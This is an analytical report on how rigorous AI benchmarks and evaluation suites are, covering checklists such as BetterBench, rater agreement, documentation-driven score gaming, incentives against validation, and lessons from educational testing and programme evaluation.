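| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | European Union | Making developers' evaluations rigorous | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility | Companies that sign the code | Companies that don't sign |
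| Evaluation Cards | *Evaluation Cards* | Showing what published results omit | 28 items of information, four kinds of flag | Software | Whether the test itself is rigorous |

The hypothetical developer's suite is private and tests an agent, so it falls outside the intended scope of both BetterBench and the Network's guidance. The EU appendix fits the suite better, but the developer would still have to work out how to demonstrate the three qualities. Many release decisions depend on private suites, and checklists for these are less developed than those for public benchmarks.

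### Applying the Network's checks to GPQA

Suppose a chemical company wants to choose between two models that will answer its scientists' questions, and is considering GPQA-Diamond. The Network recommends several checks before using an existing benchmark. The company might record these answers:

| Check | What the company finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What does the benchmark measure? | Accuracy on hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote | Clear |
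| How does that relate to the decision? | The scientists ask open questions about chemistry and don't supply four possible answers | Indirect, needs more evidence |
| Is the difficulty suitable? | If both models score above 90%, a gap of 2 percentage points is only four questions | Depends on the models |
| Are the items good enough? | There are only 198, and a model may have seen them in training | Some risk |
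| Is it practical? | It is cheap to run, and many published scores exist, though testers use different prompts | Yes, with care |

The company could reasonably use GPQA-Diamond to drop a model that does much worse than the others, but it shouldn't make the final choice on a small difference in scores. It would do better to collect questions its scientists have asked and have two chemists judge the models' answers.

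BetterBench's score of 11.0 for GPQA is consistent with this, but the company couldn't have learned any of it from the score. BetterBench gives a benchmark the same score for every user, while the benchmark's suitability depends on the decision it's used for. Reuel and colleagues say that their assessment can't show whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

The Network also tells evaluators to inspect items by hand where possible, which may be the most useful check in this example. Two chemists could read every chemistry question in a few days and would notice wrong answers, trick questions and topics unrelated to the company's work.

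### Do raters agree?

A checklist score is itself a measurement, so it should be reliable. In BetterBench, at least two authors reviewed each benchmark independently and then had to agree on a final score. They never needed a third reviewer to settle a dispute.

Reuel and colleagues' reviewers could reach agreement after talking, but the account of the scoring includes no figure for how often they agreed beforehand. Bean and colleagues' reviewers agreed only moderately, even on factual questions about benchmark papers.

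Disagreement between raters would matter most for benchmarks that score near 10, the level that counts as reasonably good. If one rater consistently scored a third of the criteria one level higher than another rater did, the average score would rise by about 1.7 points. That could lift a benchmark from 9 to above 10, but it couldn't explain the 5.5-point gap between MMLU and GPQA.

High agreement between reviewers does not always show that they can judge benchmarks consistently. Two reviewers for *Evaluation Cards* agreed very well when sorting recommendations from published papers into types, with kappas between 0.865 and 0.895 on some categories. They were not judging whether a benchmark follows those recommendations.

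### Does a high score mean a better test?

Reuel and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that score high on their assessment have fewer errors or better evidence of validity, which is the more important question. They left construct validity out of the assessment because judging it would require experts in each field to study each benchmark in depth.

MMLU's record seems at first to support the checklist. It got the lowest score, and reviewers have found wrong answer keys in about 2% of the questions that Yue and Vance examined. AI Evaluation Digest reports that Google DeepMind researchers have also found about 740 near-copies among MMLU's questions. Seventy-eight questions appear in both the "clinical knowledge" and "college medicine" sections.

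But 2% is low compared with the share of faulty problems that auditors found in FrontierMath (42%) and SWE-bench Verified (about 16%, from a partial audit). Tasks in those two benchmarks are much harder to write and check than MMLU's questions, which probably explains much of the difference. Experts had screened both benchmarks, so both would earn points for involving experts, but that criterion doesn't measure how hard the experts' job was or how well they did it.

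In BetterBench's data, benchmarks that scored higher on design also tended to score higher on *usability*, which combines the other three stages (correlation 0.69). This is encouraging if it means that careful teams are careful at every stage. But the correlation may also arise because the same raters gave both scores, or because teams with more money had more time for both. Neither score measures whether a benchmark's answers are right.

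In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could draw 100 random items from each of the 24 benchmarks, have two experts check each item, and see whether benchmarks with higher scores had fewer errors. At 15 minutes per check, this would take 1,200 hours of experts' time. With only 24 benchmarks, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.54, so it could easily miss a weaker but still useful one.

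Checklists that have reviewers examine the tasks themselves seem more likely to improve a test. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for example, improved CVE-Bench.

### Rewarding the paperwork

Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) lists 14 criteria for design, 11 for implementation, 19 for documentation and 3 for maintenance. These add up to 47, one more than the stated total. About 40% of the criteria concern documentation. BetterBench gives every criterion the same weight, so a comment in the code can add as much to a benchmark's score as an explanation of how the tasks relate to the ability under test.

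Suppose the developer applies BetterBench to its own suite and gets average scores of 10 for design, 6 for implementation, 5 for documentation and 5 for maintenance. If each stage is weighted by its number of criteria, the usability score is 5.3. The developer then spends two weeks writing guides, adding comments to the code and naming a contact person. Documentation rises to 13, maintenance to 15 and the usability score to 10.8.

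The suite would now count as reasonably good on both design and usability, but its 120 tasks are unchanged, so if 30 of them were broken before, they still would be.

Reuel and colleagues recognise that developers could game the score by meeting the easiest criteria. They reply that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met no criteria, and that they only mean to set a minimum standard. They also found that their own assessment met all the applicable criteria. This shows that an assessment can meet the criteria before anyone has tested whether its scores predict quality.

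The reply is convincing for a single benchmark. Better documentation makes a test easier to use and its faults easier to find. Yue and Vance, for instance, could look for errors in MMLU only because its questions and answers are public. The reply is less convincing when someone uses the scores to choose between benchmarks, because a well-documented test with many wrong answers may score higher than a sound one with few instructions.

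*Evaluation Cards* avoids part of this problem by giving no grades and setting no pass mark. It shows readers what is missing and leaves the judgement to them. It also tries to reduce the work for developers by collecting information automatically, because they have rarely adopted forms that they had to fill in by hand. This approach works well for omissions, such as a missing number of attempts, which readers can notice and ask about. But software that checks whether a description of the grader exists can't detect whether the grader accepts wrong answers.

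A reviewer of the hypothetical developer's suite could therefore start by spending an hour or two with a checklist to find out what the developer hasn't disclosed. Missing information about the grader or the number of attempts would be a good reason to stop and ask for it. Even if nothing were missing, the reviewer would need to read the 18 successes and a random sample of the failures before trusting the score.

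## Why has less been written about judging evaluations than about evaluating models?

Reuel and colleagues left open whether benchmarks that do well on their checklist have fewer errors. Others have noted that such questions are rarely studied. In 2024, Irregular wrote that there was considerable research on evaluating models but "comparatively little written about assessing the evaluations themselves". Stanford HAI wrote that very little research had assessed benchmark quality in a structured way. In April 2026, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* still described research on benchmark validity as limited.

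All three were introducing their own work on the problem, so they had a reason to call it neglected. Irregular also relied on experience rather than a count of papers.

### Counting the papers

*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse more than 100,000 papers from 22 AI conferences. The share of benchmark papers rose from 10.07% in 2022 (about 1,700 papers) to 18.16% in 2025 (about 3,300), although the 2025 data were incomplete.

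*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 publications (about 100 in its first version) from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with the shortcomings of benchmarks. These 11 years of critical work amount to about one fifteenth of the number of benchmark papers published in 2022 alone.

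The two counts are not strictly comparable. Eriksson and colleagues started from one well-known paper and followed its references and citations, so they will have missed some work. They also left out papers that propose new benchmarks, many of which criticise older ones. But even if they found only one critical publication in ten, the total would be about 1,100, still fewer than the number of benchmark papers from 2022.

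The raw count of papers makes the neglect look worse than it is. Some imbalance is normal, since people usually write more about what they measure than about the tools they use to measure it. One good study of a popular benchmark can also serve everyone who uses it. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, puts only seven in its "popular" tier, so a few studies could cover the most widely used ones.

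Critical work has grown quickly, but critics may have struggled to keep up with new benchmarks. Nearly 55% of the publications that Eriksson and colleagues reviewed date from 2023 or later. In a survey they cite by Röttger and colleagues, about 46% of safety benchmarks date from 2023 alone.

### Criticism and validation

Criticising a benchmark takes much less evidence than validating it. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study of a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition, and the system had learned to recognise the drain. That finding alone undermined the claim that the system could diagnose the condition.

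If the researchers had found no such shortcut, they would still have needed to show that the images covered the patients doctors see, that the labels were right and that the accuracy held in other hospitals. A critic can stop after finding one serious fault, but someone who wants to support a claim needs several kinds of evidence.

Eriksson and colleagues sort the published criticism of benchmarks into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial influence and the gaming of scores. Their list is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how many benchmarks have each fault.

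Validation is scarcer, though how scarce depends on how it is defined. About half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity, but some of that evidence was weak. Desai and colleagues write that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated in the stricter sense of checking scores against what a theory of the ability predicts.

Much of the empirical work dates from 2025 and 2026, including Bean and colleagues' review, Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues' study of saturation, and the audits by OpenAI and Epoch AI. Researchers have also begun to automate some checks. Benchmark², a method described in *BenchBench* (2026), measures whether a benchmark ranks models as other benchmarks do, whether it separates strong models from weak ones, and how often a weaker model beats a stronger one from the same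 family. Its developers applied it to 15 benchmarks. *BenchBench* itself tests how well language models design benchmarks, a skill that could greatly increase the number of tests that need checking.

If Irregular's claim means that little has been written about the quality of public benchmarks, it is therefore out of date. But there is still little work that compares scores with real outcomes or studies private suites, and these are the two kinds that matter most to the hypothetical developer. Coverage of public benchmarks is also thin. *Evaluation Cards* lists 635 benchmarks, and the 56 that Desai and colleagues studied would be about 9% of that number. The correlations Desai and colleagues report also can't show whether the answer keys are right.

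### Rewards for building and winning

The wrong answer keys in MMLU help test explanations for why evaluations get less scrutiny than models, because researchers were still finding more of them five years after the benchmark appeared. The questions are public, most have a definite right answer, and a subject expert can check them without training in measurement. So secrecy, missing data and the difficulty of defining an ability can't explain why these errors lasted.

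Professional rewards can help explain why less has been written about judging evaluations than about evaluating models. Eriksson and colleagues quote an earlier review that found an "incentive mismatch" between doing high-quality evaluations and publishing new models. They also link the poor documentation of benchmarks partly to the low status of data work in machine learning, citing studies by Sambasivan and colleagues and by Orr and Crawford. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that researchers who refuse to compete on benchmarks are likely to harm their careers significantly. Their argument comes from political philosophy, not from a study of careers.

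In 2025, nearly one paper in five at the conferences that Xue and colleagues studied was about a benchmark, so low status can't be the whole explanation. The field evidently rewards people for building benchmarks, but seems to reward them much less for checking someone else's.

*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers on geospatial models, which analyse data such as satellite images. The number of benchmarks used in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Few people have a reason to validate a test that nobody else will use. Maintenance also suffers. The *AISafetyBenchExplorer* catalogue classes the code repositories of 137 of its 195 safety benchmarks as stale.

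Other fields have the opposite pattern. A 2021 study by Koch and colleagues, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that most research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that the dominant ones came from a handful of elite institutions. Concentration should make validation easier, since one careful study would benefit many users, but MMLU shows that concentration alone doesn't ensure validation.

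Conferences have started to give more recognition to work on evaluation. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS set up a track for datasets, benchmarks and evaluation methods, which papers about algorithms had often not covered. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed it the Evaluations & Datasets Track and broadened its scope to treat evaluation as a scientific subject in its own right. In its call for papers, NeurIPS expects each submission to state which claims it supports, under what assumptions and with what limits. NeurIPS (2026) announced in May that a challenge in which researchers try to reproduce published results had also become an official track.

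These changes make it easier to publish a study that checks an existing test. However, a requirement to state claims is weaker than a requirement to test them. Another new rule is also weaker: NeurIPS (2026) requires every dataset submission to include machine-readable information about how the dataset was made and what its limits are. Both rules could improve documentation without improving the tests.

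### Commercial interest in good numbers

Companies use benchmark scores to attract customers and investors. Eriksson and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI. They also cite research showing that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The organisations with the most resources to check benchmarks are therefore often the ones with scores to advertise.

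Branford and Kraft give two examples of how this can distort results. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In the second example, OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret until OpenAI announced its model o3. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Branford and Kraft accept that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard to prove.

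But companies also gain from finding faults in evaluations that make their models look weak. Epoch AI found such faults when it corrected FrontierMath, and OpenAI found them when it audited coding benchmarks. A commercial motive therefore affects which faults people look for more than whether they look at all. Errors that raise scores are more likely to go unexamined, although OpenAI did disclose contamination on SWE-bench Verified.

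### Who pays for a better test?

Lack of money only partly explains the gap. Testing BetterBench's scores against error rates would take 1,200 hours of expert work, which at $150 an hour would cost $180,000. That is comparable to what OpenAI reportedly spent on one ARC-AGI score. Cost is a bigger obstacle for studies of real outcomes. The laboratory trial in biology took many times as many hours and was still too small.

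The question is who has a reason to pay. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark's validity as a public good, meaning that many people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay. Let *V*(*B*) be the value to society of a benchmark with validity *B*, and *C*(*I*) the cost of investing *I* in it. Society should keep investing until the benefit of a little more investment equals its cost:

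*V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*).

A private producer captures only a share α of the benefit, so it stops when

α × *V*′(*B*) × ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*).

Because α is less than 1, the producer stops too early.

The same problem affects the hypothetical developer. Suppose it would bear only a fifth of the loss from releasing a dangerous model, or 20 out of 100, while the victims of attacks would bear the rest. Safeguards still cost the developer 5. It could improve its suite so that it catches 90% of dangerous models instead of 70%, with false alarms staying at 10%:

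| Expected loss per model | Suite catches 70% | Suite catches 90% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone together | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| To the developer | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The developer would pay at most 0.3 for an improvement worth 1.9. Making the developer liable for the full loss would remove this difference, and a government or charity could also fund the work.

Esposito and Zhang's theory has a limitation that matters here. They write a model's score as

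*s* = *q* + ξ + ε/*B*,

where *q* is its true quality, ξ is systematic bias and ε is random noise. Raising *B* reduces only the noise. Contamination and measuring the wrong ability also appear in ξ, which *B* doesn't affect. In effect, *B* describes how well a benchmark separates the best models, so a hard and secret set of chess problems could have a high *B* even if its designers called it a test of medical reasoning. The argument that producers invest too little applies to both kinds of error, but the formula describes only one of them well.

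### Missing data, secret items and short lives

Missing item-level data makes faults harder to find, but it doesn't explain why people keep using benchmarks after learning about their faults. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text, could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. People still used it widely after 2024.

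Secret items are a harder problem. Esposito and Zhang distinguish publishing the items, which exposes them to contamination, from publishing the procedure, which lets outsiders judge how the designers wrote and checked the items. They recommend that designers keep the items secret and keep replacing them, but make their procedures public and have independent oversight. A reviewer could then learn, for instance, that two experts had solved each of the developer's 120 tasks, but would still have to take the developer's word for it or get access to the tasks.

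Benchmarks can also become too easy for models before anyone finishes studying them. Esposito and Zhang cite a finding that models beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its release. They expect replacements to become increasingly expensive, because questions that separate the best models require rare expertise. They assume this in their theory, though they also present data from micro1, a platform for expert work, on the higher pay such experts receive.

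Fast saturation is a serious obstacle for a randomised trial that takes a year to plan, run and publish. It is a weaker reason to skip quicker checks, and saturated benchmarks often stay in use. Xue and colleagues found that the number of papers using MMLU, GSM8K and MATH rose sharply from 2023, two years after the paper that introduced MMLU. An early review of MMLU's answer keys would have helped all its later users. Some findings also remain useful after a benchmark falls out of use, such as how a multiple-choice format affects model rankings.

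### No true value, and little training in measurement

Nobody can check a reasoning benchmark against a model's true reasoning ability the way a laboratory can check a thermometer against a known temperature. Desai and colleagues point out that designers can compare a new benchmark with older ones, but that the older ones may be invalid too. The researchers therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks.

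Validation is harder without a true value to compare against, but Cronbach and Meehl developed their approach because psychologists had none either. Many useful checks, such as whether an answer key is right or whether a maintainer would merge a change, also have a fairly firm standard.

Lack of training may be why AI researchers took so long to borrow these methods, but lack of reward may matter too. Branford and Kraft cite several studies that criticise computer scientists for rarely defining what they measure or testing whether they have measured it. Engineers in other fields, however, calibrate their instruments routinely. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported a margin of error, and lack of reward explains that omission more easily than lack of training, because most machine-learning researchers know enough statistics to calculate one.

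Incentives therefore best explain why people neglect cheap checks. The cost of studies, the short life of tests and the lack of a true value to compare scores against matter more in explaining why people neglect the expensive work of showing what a score means or predicts.

### What educational testing had

Educational and psychological testing faced some of the same pressures and still built a practice of validation. The American Psychological Association published technical recommendations for tests in 1954, and two organisations of educational researchers published their own in 1955. Joint standards have existed since 1966 and are now called the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three professional associations share responsibility for them and issued the latest edition in 2014.

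The standards include requirements that few AI benchmarks meet. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, they require evidence about a test's internal structure when someone treats a single total score as a meaningful summary. The hypothetical developer would therefore have to justify combining its four groups of tasks into one score of 15%.

Courts gave test users in the United States a strong reason to collect such evidence. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not require a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that they were related to performance in those jobs. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court held that Florida couldn't deny pupils a diploma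 for failing a test unless it showed that the test covered what schools had taught.

In both cases, the people who took the test suffered from its faults and could sue. AI tests are given to models, so the people harmed by a faulty test are not the ones who took it. If the hypothetical developer's suite misses a danger, the victims may never learn that the suite existed. A company that faces stricter regulation because of a benchmark score has a clearer reason to sue. Such lawsuits would expose tests that overstate a model's danger, but would do little about tests that understate it.

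Educational testers also have far more pupils to study than AI evaluators have models. If two tests correlate at 0.30 across 5,000 pupils, the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.33. With the 53 models in Desai and colleagues' study, it would run from 0.03 to 0.53, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because many models are closely related. Pupils also change less than models from one year to the next, so evidence about an educational test stays useful for longer.

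### What programme evaluation had

*Programme evaluation*, the study of whether projects such as reading schemes or job-training courses are effective, is a closer match for AI suites. It grew quickly in the United States after a 1965 education law required school districts to evaluate the projects it funded. Scriven coined the term "meta-evaluation" in 1969. In 1981, a joint committee of professional associations published standards for judging whether an evaluation is useful, feasible, ethical and accurate.

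Programme evaluators usually have neither a stable test nor thousands of test-takers. They may study one project once, for one client with a decision to make. A meta-evaluator therefore reads the plan, the data and the reasoning, and judges whether they support the conclusion. METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey in much the same way and found flaws without using correlations.

| Condition | Educational testing | Programme evaluation | AI evaluation |
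|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to check | Lawsuits by test-takers | Demands from funders | Mostly voluntary |
| Professional standards | Joint standards since 1966 | Joint standards since 1981 | Several recent sets, none dominant |
| Stable tests | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Number tested | Often thousands | Often one programme | Dozens or hundreds of models |

The comparison suggests that the speed of change in AI is only part of the explanation. Unstable tests rule out some of the statistical methods that educational testers use, but a suite can still be reviewed carefully. The larger difference is that few people can require such a review in AI.

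AI evaluation has professional organisations. One of them, the International Open Benchmark Council (BenchCouncil), planned its 18th symposium for November 2026, and its *Bench 2026* (2026) describes the aim of making evaluation a unified scientific and engineering practice. A symposium can spread good methods, but it can't stop careless evaluators from working.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a programme to accredit auditors of AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. They base this on the body that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. At present, they write, developers usually give outsiders access through individually negotiated contracts and can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

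A reviewer of the hypothetical developer's suite would have the same problem if the developer chose and paid the reviewer and could block the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.
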